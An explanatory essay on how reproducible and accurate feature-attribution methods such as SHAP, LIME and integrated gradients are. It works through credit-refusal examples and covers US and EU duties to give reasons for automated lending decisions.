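# Testing AI Explanation Methods: Reproducibility, Margin of Error and Independent Checks

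## Explanations as measurements

Explanation methods are procedures for finding which inputs or internal parts of a machine-learning model led to a particular output. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use them because many modern models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can work out by inspecting the model. The most common kind of explanation, a feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. People usually see only the top of the resulting list. The list resembles an instrument's readout and raises the same questions about whether a second reading agrees with the first, how far off a reading may be, and whether someone other than the owner can check it.

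*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why explanations should be tested for reproducibility. A lender's credit-risk model rejects an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. The lender runs an explanation tool, which lists the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan duration as the top three features. A second run of the same tool, on the same model and application, replaces all three with savings status, checking account status and credit history, though the refusal is unchanged. If Alice wants to apply again, the first list suggests asking for a smaller or shorter loan, and the second suggests building up her savings. Alice is an invented name, but the lists come from real runs on German Credit, a public set of loan records with 16 features per applicant.

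### How the explainers work

A trained model is a function whose internal settings a computer has adjusted to fit past cases, here old loans with known outcomes. These settings stay fixed after training. The model *f* takes an application *x*, a row of *d* feature values, and returns a single number *f*(*x*), such as the probability that the loan will default. The lender refuses the loan if this number is too high. An explainer is a separate procedure that takes *f* and *x* and returns *d* attributions, one per feature. It has its own settings and often its own random draws, so it can give different reasons for the same decision.

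SHAP is a family of tools built on an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. SHAP compares the model's output when a feature has the applicant's value with the output when the feature counts as absent, and repeats the comparison for different subsets of the other features. A model needs some value in every field, so SHAP fills the absent ones from background data, a set of reference cases. The Shapley value of a feature *i* is a weighted sum of these differences in output:

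$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\,i}w(S)\,\bigl[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\bigr],\qquad w(S)=\frac{1}{d\,\binom{d-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the features that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. The term *v<sub>x</sub>*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and all others take their values from rows of the background data. *S* ∪ {*i*} is *S* with feature *i* added, so the square bracket is the change in output from adding *i*. The weight *w*(*S*) is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when SHAP adds all *d* features one at a time in random order. Its formula divides by *d* because *i* is equally likely to come at any of the *d* positions. It also divides by the number of ways to choose |*S*| features, the size of *S*, from the other *d* − 1, because each choice is equally likely.

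Hwang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an applicant who has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. The following calculation for savings uses invented figures for the predicted risk of default.

| Features already present (*S*) | Risk without savings | Risk with savings | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1/3 |
| Payment history | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1/6 |
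| Loan size | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Payment history and loan size | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum of the changes is 0.20. The same eight risk figures give attributions of 0.15 for loan size and −0.05 for payment history, which lowered the risk. The three attributions add up to 0.30, which is the difference between this applicant's risk (0.50) and the average risk over the background data (0.20).

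For each feature, the sum has four terms when there are three features and 32,768 when there are 16, as in German Credit. Every term needs averages over many background rows, so most SHAP tools that work on any model estimate the sum from a sample. Hwang and colleagues used at most 1,024 feature subsets and 100 background rows, a number of rows common in the official SHAP tutorials. Alice's reasons changed because the second run drew a different sample.

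LIME generates many variants of the application by changing feature values at random, obtains the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original. It then fits a linear formula to those predictions, and the formula's coefficients are the attributions. The method relies on a linear approximation being good enough near this applicant, even though the model may curve sharply elsewhere. The attributions depend on how large an area counts as "near" and, as with sampled SHAP, on the random draws.

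Gradient methods use the gradient of *f*, which lists, for each feature, how fast the output changes when that feature alone rises slightly. A saliency map reports these slopes at the applicant's own values. A slope can mislead. For example, if an applicant's income is already so high that a little more would not change the output, the slope is near zero even though income mattered a great deal. Integrated gradients, a later method, addresses this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the applicant, then multiplying by the feature's change along that line. Neither method makes random draws, so reruns on a fixed model should agree. Both need slopes from inside the model, which a neural network has and a decision tree lacks. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) therefore classes them as specific to certain models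 and Shapley values as usable on any. SHAP's general-purpose versions and LIME need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A measurement starts from a measurand, the exactly defined quantity it is meant to estimate. "The reasons for Alice's refusal" is too vague to be a measurand, but "the Shapley values of this model for this application, with the lender's full training data as background" is precise enough. Once the model, the application and the background are fixed, the formula has exactly one answer, even if computing it is impractical, and choosing a different background defines a different measurand.

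The error of a result is its distance from the measurand, and it has two parts:

result = true value + bias + random error

Averaging many runs reduces random error, which varies from run to run, but not bias, which is the same in every run.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same tester repeats the same procedure under the same conditions, as Alice's lender did. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different testers measure the same quantity with their own set-ups, as when an auditor uses her own software and her own sample of background rows. Good repeatability does not guarantee reproducibility, because each tester may consistently get a different number from the others. Machine-learning papers often use these terms differently. Gan and colleagues, for example, use "reproducibility" to mean getting the same results when rerunning the pipeline on the same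 data, which a measurement laboratory would call repeatability.

The margin of error is the half-width of an interval around the estimate, at a stated confidence level and for stated sources of error. Suppose that in the worked example, savings came out at 0.20 ± 0.03 and loan size at 0.15 ± 0.03, both at 95% confidence. The intervals overlap, so the order of the two reasons is less certain than it looks from the estimates alone. A margin calculated only from reruns covers random error but not bias.

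Alice's case shows how much error reruns can miss. Suppose the lender responds to the two conflicting lists by fixing the seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, so that the tool draws the same sample every time. Alice now gets the first list on every run, and repeatability is perfect. But the lender could as easily have fixed the seed that produced the second list, which would have been just as repeatable. Ties aside, two lists with no feature in common cannot both contain the three features with the largest Shapley values for one model, one applicant and one background, so at least one of the two seeds gives a wrong answer on every run. Fixing the seed removed none of the error and turned it from random error into bias, which reruns cannot detect.

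Hwang and colleagues found a less artificial example of the same thing. Reruns agree much better when the background data is shrunk with K-Means, an algorithm that groups similar rows and keeps one weighted representative of each group. They compared the results with explanations that used the whole training background, on a set of 45,000 borrower records called Give Me Some Credit. For a decision-tree model, the top three features differed from that reference by more than a set threshold in 89% of cases with K-Means and in 6% with plain random samples. The threshold came from randomly perturbed rankings. They are reluctant to call this difference an error, since a compressed background defines a different target. That seems right, but whether the K-Means figures are biased also depends on what the lender undertook to report. They are biased if it undertook to report Shapley values against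 all its past borrowers, but may be accurate if the comparison was meant to be with the representatives. Readers can't tell what the figures measure unless the lender states which background it used.

Most explanations have no reference value to check them against. Gan and colleagues note that the true interpretation of a model is rarely observable, so researchers study stability instead, because an explanation that changes dramatically under small disturbances is unlikely to be right. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since fixing a method's random seed makes it repeat the same result whether or not that result is correct.

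### Who needs the test

Three parties have a stake in Alice's list. The provider, here the lender, owns the model, chooses the explainer and its settings, and issues the list. The recipient, Alice, sees one list from one run. She has no access to the model, so she can't learn that a second run would have given other reasons. An independent auditor checks the provider's explanations with whatever access the provider or the law allows. The provider is best equipped to test its own explanations, but it has an interest in the outcome and can rerun the explainer until it gets a convenient list.

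Banks already do some checking internally. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from FinRegLab, a US research organisation that studies financial technology, describes how lenders can validate the reliability of an explanation technique in the setting where they use it. It also includes independent validation among the risk-management processes expected of banks, though the independent validators can be a separate team at the same bank. Outside tests matter because a lender may be legally required to give an explanation to someone who cannot test it herself.

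### The duty to give reasons in US lending

In the United States the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a consumer lender that refuses a completed application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A statement of reasons must give the principal reason or reasons, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

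The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that a lender using a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If either of Alice's lists holds the true principal reasons, the other omits all three, so a lender that sends whichever list came up first does not know whether its notice is correct.

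US law requires accuracy but does not specify a tolerance, a margin of error or a method, and it does not require a second run to agree with the first. The interpretation gives two example methods. One picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Lenders may use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results, a phrase the CFPB does not define. The two examples can pick out different reasons for the same person because they use different reference groups, so in effect the law accepts more than one measurand. Both also require each factor to have its own score, as on a points-based scorecard. A neural network does not produce such scores, so lenders need something like SHAP to construct them.

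The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 on notices for decisions that rest on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons is in the regulation itself. The April 2026 amendments described in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination and special-purpose credit programmes, and do not change that duty.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

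The European Union's AI Act gives people a similar right. It covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Assessing loan applications is a high-risk use, as Euronews (2025) reported. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision affects her legally or in a similarly significant way and she considers its effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 contains no standard of accuracy or repeatability and, unlike the American interpretation, does not use the word "accurately". Both of Alice's lists are clear, and she could find either meaningful.

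In practice, she could rely on Article 86 only from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amending act published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones until then the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and the main duties attached to them. The European Commission gives the same date in its guidance. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, which formally applies from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But while the Omnibus was still a proposal, the Commission told member states that Article 86 would have no practical effect as long as no system counted as high-risk, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Even after 2 December 2027, the Act covers a private lender's system that was in service before that date only if the system's design later changes significantly.

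## Why explanation methods disagree about the same decision

Neither the American nor the European rules prescribe an explanation method, so a lender and an auditor may explain the same refusal with different tools. If their attributions differ, both may be right, because the tools can estimate different quantities. In that case, more computing will not remove the difference.

### Two exact answers for one case

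Suppose a lender uses the model *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub>. The feature *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if an applicant has large debts and 0 otherwise, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if she recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The lender refuses her if the output is 1, which requires both problems. The decision to explain is the refusal of an applicant who has both, (1, 1).

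Two testers calculate Shapley values, each with a background of one row. The first uses (0, 0), a borrower with neither problem. The second uses (1, 0), a borrower who has large debts but pays on time. With only two features, they can work through every subset.

| Features taken from the applicant | Output with background (0, 0) | Output with background (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0·0 = 0 | 1·0 = 0 |
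| Debts | 1·0 = 0 | 1·0 = 0 |
| Missed payment | 0·1 = 0 | 1·1 = 1 |
| Both | 1·1 = 1 | 1·1 = 1 |

With two features, a Shapley value is the average of two changes in output: the change from adding the feature first, and the change from adding it after the other one. The first tester gets

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5$$

and the second gets

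$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1$$

Neither result contains any sampling error, and the two contributions in each add up to 1, as they should. The debts and the missed payment contribute equally when the applicant is compared with a borrower who has neither problem, but only the missed payment sets her apart from a borrower who also has large debts. A feature always gets zero if the applicant and the background row have the same value for it, because swapping identical values changes nothing.

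A background with equal numbers of the two rows gives (0.25, 0.75), halfway between. Suppose a tester wants the values for a loan portfolio with that even mix, but her random sample of 100 rows contains 60 of (1, 0). Her result is (0.2, 0.8), and the difference from (0.25, 0.75) is sampling error. If she had chosen the 60–40 mix on purpose, (0.2, 0.8) would be exactly right for a different measurand.

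Changing the method can matter less than changing the background. For this case, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (0.5, 0.5) when the baseline is (0, 0), and (0, 1) when it is (1, 0). The two methods differ on some other models. For the cube of *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, while Shapley values are 170 and 46. They differ because integrated gradients moves both features together along a straight line, while the Shapley calculation switches them one at a time. Both pairs are calculated correctly and add up to 216.

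### The choices that define the measurand

Shapley values for the same model decision can differ depending on how absent features are handled. They have a reputation for being the one right answer, and advocates of SHAP often cite the theorem that only one way of dividing a game's winnings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem applies only once every subset of players has a known payoff. A game's rules supply those payoffs, but for a model, someone has to choose what the output is when features are absent, and each choice produces its own Shapley values.

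The baseline is part of that decision, and Sundararajan and Najmi suggest fitting it to the purpose of the explanation. For a refused loan, it could match the applicant on everything she cannot change, such as her age, so that only features she can change receive any credit. Alice might find such an explanation more useful. But a lender could also hide any awkward reason by matching the baseline to the applicant on that feature, without changing the model. A baseline that excludes what the applicant cannot change would also be a poor basis for an American refusal notice, which must not omit a principal reason just because she cannot change it.

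The tester also has to choose how to fill in absent features when features are correlated. Marginal filling takes their values from background rows regardless of the present features. Conditional filling uses only values that fit with the present features. For example, if the applicant's income is present and high, the tester fills in her missing savings from people with high incomes.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference between conditional and marginal filling with the model *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>1</sub>, which ignores the second feature. In the data, the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. For the case (1, 1), conditional filling raises the output from 0.5 to 1 as soon as either feature is present, because knowing one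 reveals the other. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. Under marginal filling, setting the second feature to 1 leaves the average output at 0.5, so the attributions are 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

Janzing and colleagues explain the difference in causal terms. Conditional filling corresponds to observing that a feature has a certain value, which also gives information about other features. Marginal filling corresponds to intervening, which means setting one input by hand and leaving the others as they were. They argue that a tester who wants to learn which inputs produced an output should intervene. They are referring only to causation from the model's inputs to its output, so the resulting attribution does not show that missing a payment makes a person default, or that a change in her life would have the effect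 the attribution suggests.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional filling and used marginal filling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think marginal filling gives the right quantity, which would mean researchers who worked on better estimates of the conditional version were improving the wrong one.

Sundararajan and Najmi found a similar problem with conditional filling on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling gave non-zero attributions to the other seven as well. The method also fails when values are rare. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, any one of them is enough to identify her, and all ten features get the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough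 to cause this. The usual remedy is to count nearby values as matches, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to match.

Marginal filling also has a serious weakness, which is that it can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held an account for 30 years. Such cases are absent from the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still recommend marginal filling as the default for tree-based models on tabular data, with a discussion of conditional filling where features are structurally linked. I think the case for marginal filling is even stronger for refusal notices, because American rules require lenders to give the factors they actually considered or scored. Conditional filling suits other questions, such as whether a model's scores track ethnicity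 through other features.

Even methods that are all called "marginal" can differ in how they fill in absent features. They can take all the values from one background row, or take each value from a different row, which destroys the correlations among the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product model and a background split evenly between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The average output is 0.5 with whole rows and 0.25 with mixed rows, so for the case (1, 1), each feature's attribution is 0.25 with whole rows and 0.375 with mixed rows.

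The tester must also choose which output to explain, and the attributions can change with that choice even when the risk formula stays the same. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique? (2021)* raises this issue for a logistic model, which can report log-odds, a probability or an accept-or-reject decision. Suppose the risk score is 0.2 for the background borrower, large debts add 0.3, and a short employment history adds 0.1. The applicant has both and scores 0.6. If the output is the score, the attributions are 0.3 for debts and 0.1 for employment history. If the output is the decision, with refusal above 0.55, neither problem alone would lead to a refusal, so the attributions are 0.5 each. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 0.45, debts alone are enough for a refusal, and the attributions become 1 for debts and 0 for employment history.

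Finally, the order of a list depends on whether the tester ranks attributions by signed or absolute value. Suppose a good payment history lowers an applicant's risk by 0.25, low savings raise it by 0.20 and a large loan raises it by 0.15. Ranking by absolute value puts payment history first, although it counted in her favour. A refusal notice needs the signed order. Research papers often rank by absolute value, as Hwang and colleagues do when they measure how far reruns agree. A "top feature" in such a study therefore need not be a reason for refusal.

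### How often methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited through explainability groups and mailing lists, so the figure is for keen users of explanations and is probably not typical of data scientists in general.

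All but one of the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. The table applies them to two invented explanations of a model with three features. The first assigns 0.5 to debts, −0.3 to savings and 0.2 to income, and the second assigns 0.4 to debts, −0.3 to income and −0.2 to savings. The table ranks features by absolute value.

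| Measure | What it captures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top-*k* features in common (here *k* = 3) | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
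| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same relative order | 2/3 |

A report that gave only feature agreement would make these two explanations look identical, even though they disagree on whether income helped or hurt.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and four gradient methods on six kinds of predictive model. The four datasets covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in several cases, meaning one method's ranking partly reversed the other's. Agreement was worse on news text, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

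Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. The defendants' data has only seven features, so the researchers could run Kernel SHAP on all 128 subsets. They increased the sample sizes of other methods until the results settled. The pattern of agreement suggests another cause. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Agreement between the two groups was consistently weaker.

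Explanation methods can disagree about the same decision because they measure different things. Take the linear model *f* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and the case (1, 5). A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. The slopes are 2 and 1, so it ranks the first feature higher. Integrated gradients measures how much of the output each feature supplied relative to a baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions are 2 and 5, so it ranks the second feature higher. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about plain gradients and Kernel SHAP, which compute such different things that it would be strange if they agreed.

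I think this is correct as mathematics, but it does not solve the problem for the people in the study. They treated the methods as interchangeable, and an applicant who receives a list of reasons cannot tell a slope from a contribution. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one to rely on. When one of the two came from Kernel SHAP, participants chose it two-thirds of the time. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, how recent its paper was, and how well the result matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no clear way to do so, and only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

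### Fixing the measurand in advance

The most direct response is to specify the quantity before calculating it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this, covering the model and output to explain, the definition of a feature, the baseline, how absent features are filled in, the sampling design, and evidence that the result is sound. The definition of a feature is easy to overlook. If a lender's software splits "housing" into separate columns for owning, renting and living rent-free, each column may rank low even though housing as a whole matters a lot.

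They also give a procedure for two methods that disagree. The first step is to check that both explain the same output with the same features. The second is to compare their baselines and how they treat absent features. The third is to estimate each method's calculation error by running it with more computation. There is a real disagreement to report only if the first two steps find no differences and the errors are too small to account for the gap. The two testers in the worked example would stop at the second step, because their baselines differ.

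A complete specification makes results comparable, but it does not determine which quantity a lender should choose. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, provided that the report states the baseline and does not present the result as the only possible one. That standard is fair for a research paper but protects Alice less well, because a lender could calculate attributions under ten specifications and publish the most convenient one, fully documented. Someone, preferably not the lender, therefore has to choose the specification before the results are calculated. Some choice is unavoidable, because proofs show that no attribution method can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

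A more modest approach keeps several measurands and looks for cases where the choice between them makes no difference. *GRANITE (2026)* traces disagreement to two sources, how absent features are filled in and how joint effects are divided among features, and searches for regions of the data where explanations agree. In the product model, borrowers with large debts form such a region, because *x*<sub>1</sub> is always 1 and the model reduces to *x*<sub>2</sub>. If the applicant and the background both come from this group, the full attribution goes to the missed payment however the tester divides joint effects. This comparison is narrower, because it no longer covers what the debts contributed.

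### Training models so that explainers agree

A developer can reduce disagreement by changing the model instead of the explanations. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to make plain gradients and integrated gradients agree. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the weight given to agreement. They measured agreement with two correlations, one between the attributions themselves and one between their ranks, because either can be high while the other is low.

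On a dataset of Californian house prices, pairwise rank agreement between the two gradient methods rose from 87% to 96% on cases the network had not seen. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, which went from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity price dataset, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets in the study.

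The gain probably occurred because the training made the networks simpler. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path, and the easiest way to make that average match the slope at the path's end is to keep the slope nearly constant, as in a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues expected this effect when they chose the pair. They also say that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable, though it makes the choice of explainer matter less.

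For a lender that hasn't built its model yet, this may be worth a small loss of accuracy. It doesn't help an auditor when the model is already in use, because retraining would produce explanations of a different model. It also doesn't settle which quantity an explanation should measure. The model 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> is linear, yet its slopes and contributions still rank the features in opposite orders. Changing the baseline would change the contributions again.

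### Agreement as evidence of truth

If several methods do agree, it seems natural to trust them more. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, develop this idea from the philosophy of science, where a result is more credible when procedures with different weaknesses all lead to it. They cite the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". The idea is especially attractive for explanations because there is rarely a known right answer to check them against.

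Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their mistakes are independent. Suppose that two methods each identify the most important of 16 features correctly 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 15 features. They will both be right in 49% of cases and make the same mistake in only 0.6%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they agree in every case and are still right only 70% of the time, the same as either method alone.

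Explanation methods often have so much in common that they should agree whether or not they are right. Kernel SHAP, like LIME, fits a weighted linear formula to the model's outputs on altered inputs. In tests by Krishna and colleagues, the rank correlation between the two methods on photographs was 0.90 when both used the same image segments. Both methods are also vulnerable because they query the model on unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer builds a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones, so that neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP detects the discrimination.

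Schuster and Boge recognise that all methods may agree and still be wrong, so they add the condition that each method must first give consistent explanations across related cases. This would exclude methods whose results are largely noise. It would not catch the attack, because a method that the attack misleads in the same way every time still gives consistent explanations.

The argument has a further problem when methods measure different quantities. For the model 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and the case (1, 1), the slopes are 2 and 1, and so are the contributions relative to (0, 0). For the case (1, 5), the slopes are still 2 and 1, but the contributions are 2 and 5. The methods agreed on the first case only because both of its values happened to be 1, and neither became less accurate on the second. Schuster and Boge ask for agreement only "in comparable contexts", which could exclude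 such comparisons if "comparable" requires that the methods measure the same quantity.

Under that condition, agreement can be good evidence that the calculation is correct. One tester might use an exact algorithm for tree-based models while another samples subsets with her own code, both working from the same model, case and background. If their results match, both have probably calculated the specified quantity correctly, but the match doesn't show that they specified the right quantity. If both testers in the worked example had used (0, 0), they would have agreed on (0.5, 0.5), which is the wrong answer for an applicant who wants to know why her equally indebted neighbour got a loan.

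## How much explanations vary between runs and retrained models

Two testers who agree on what to measure can still get different lists, because most explainers estimate attributions from random samples. If the lender retrains its model between the two tests, the list can also change because the new model works differently.

### Where randomness enters

Model training involves chance at several points. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the training records in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, draws a random sample of records for each tree. Retraining with new random draws usually produces a different model, and the Shapley values of that model are a different quantity to measure.

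SHAP then draws a sample of rows as its background data. In the earlier example of an evenly mixed loan portfolio, a sample with a 60–40 mix changed the attributions from (0.25, 0.75) to (0.2, 0.8). These sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so halving them takes four times as many rows.

With many features, SHAP also has to sample the feature subsets. Eight features have only 256 subsets, so SHAP can try them all, but 16 features have 65,536, and a sample of 1,024 covers less than 2% of them. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on fixed neural networks with a fixed baseline, so only subset sampling could make the results vary. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the average distance between two runs was about 83,000 with 25 samples, 0.45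 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. The first distance is so large probably because 25 samples cannot determine 30 attributions, but 25 was the default in the software library they used. The number of samples needed for stable results also differed between models trained on the same data, so a setting that suits one model may be too low for its replacement.

LIME draws new variants of the application on every run, from across the whole range of the data and not just near the applicant. If the tester defines "near" narrowly, only a few variants carry much weight, and the fitted formula depends on where they happened to fall. LIME also usually keeps only a few features, so a small change in the fit can replace one reason with another.

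### An early test for LIME

One of the first formal tests of whether reruns agree came from credit scoring. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed running LIME several times on the same case and calculating two scores from 0 to 100. One of these, the Variables Stability Index, is the average share of features that two runs have in common. If each run lists seven features and two runs share five, that pair scores 5/7, or about 71 out of 100.

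The Coefficients Stability Index checks whether a feature's coefficient is also similar across runs. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap. Wide intervals overlap more easily than narrow ones, so a tester could raise the score by using fewer random variants, which makes every run less precise.

Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a model trained on Italian loan records, with ten LIME runs per borrower. For one borrower, LIME gave consistent reasons with suitable settings, but the reasons changed from run to run when the neighbourhood width and another fitting parameter were poorly chosen. They warn that agreement between runs does not show that LIME's formula is close to the model. For example, a very wide neighbourhood can give stable results that describe borrowers in general better than the one being explained.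 Their follow-up, *OptiLIME* (2020), therefore looks for the most stable settings that keep the formula close enough to the model's outputs.

### Three ways to compare two runs

The simplest comparison treats the two sets of attributions, φ and φ′, as points and measures the straight-line distance between them. This is the Euclidean distance:

$$D_{E}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

The top-*k* Jaccard distance ignores the numbers and compares only which features make the list. If *T* and *T*′ are the two sets of top-*k* features, it is

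$$D_{J}=1-\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}$$

For the top three features, the distance is 0 if the sets are identical, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. The order of features within the top three doesn't affect the distance.

Rank-biased overlap does take order into account. It compares the first feature on each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and gives more weight to the top of the lists. Hwang and colleagues define it as

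$$S=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\,\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{\,d},\qquad p=1-\frac1d$$

where *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of the first ℓ features that the two lists have in common. The distance is 1 − *S*.

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as three invented runs for one applicant show.

| Feature | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.132 |
| Account status | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
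| Credit history | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| Loan amount | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Loan duration | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| Existing loans | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.031 |

The Euclidean distance between runs A and B is only 0.008, but their top three features are completely different, so the Jaccard distance is 1. Their rank-biased distance is 0.49, the maximum when both lists contain the same six features. Runs A and C are much further apart in Euclidean distance (0.088), but they rank the features identically, so the other two distances are 0.

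An applicant who sees only the top three features would care about the difference between A and B but wouldn't notice the one between A and C. But the change from A to B doesn't mean the explainer made a large error, because all six features matter about equally and a list of three has to leave out half of them.

### How often SHAP changes its reasons

Hwang and colleagues used these distances to measure how much SHAP explanations vary. They changed one seed to retrain the model and a separate seed to redraw the explainer's 100 background rows while keeping the model fixed. They made five runs of each kind, which gave ten pairs to compare for every person. The study covered four datasets and five types of model, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables of data.

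The explainer seed did not control how Kernel SHAP samples feature subsets. This matters only for German Credit, because the other three datasets have ten features or fewer, few enough for the sampling budget to cover every subset.

To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with distances between randomly generated explanations. For the Euclidean distance, they divided a total attribution of *T* = 0.4 at random among the features, with most of it going to a leading group. The typical distance between two such explanations is

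$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bigl(1-r\,a^2-(d-r)\,b^2\bigr)}{\kappa+1}}$$

where *r* is the number of features in the leading group, *a* is the average share of the total that each of them gets, *b* is the average share of each remaining feature, and a higher *κ* means less random variation. They tried a range of settings and used the lowest result as the threshold. With ten features, this comes to about 0.125, far above either distance in the worked example. Real Euclidean distances almost never exceeded the threshold: in the main results, the share rounds to 0% for every dataset and model. With such a high threshold, that says little about whether the reasons stayed the same.

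For the other two distances, they randomly perturbed a common ranking and again used the lowest average distance as the threshold. The table shows results for the FT-Transformer when only the explainer seed changed and the background rows were a plain random sample. The leading feature is the one with the largest absolute attribution.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Top-3 distance above threshold | Leading feature differs |
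|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% of pairs | 4.4% of pairs |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
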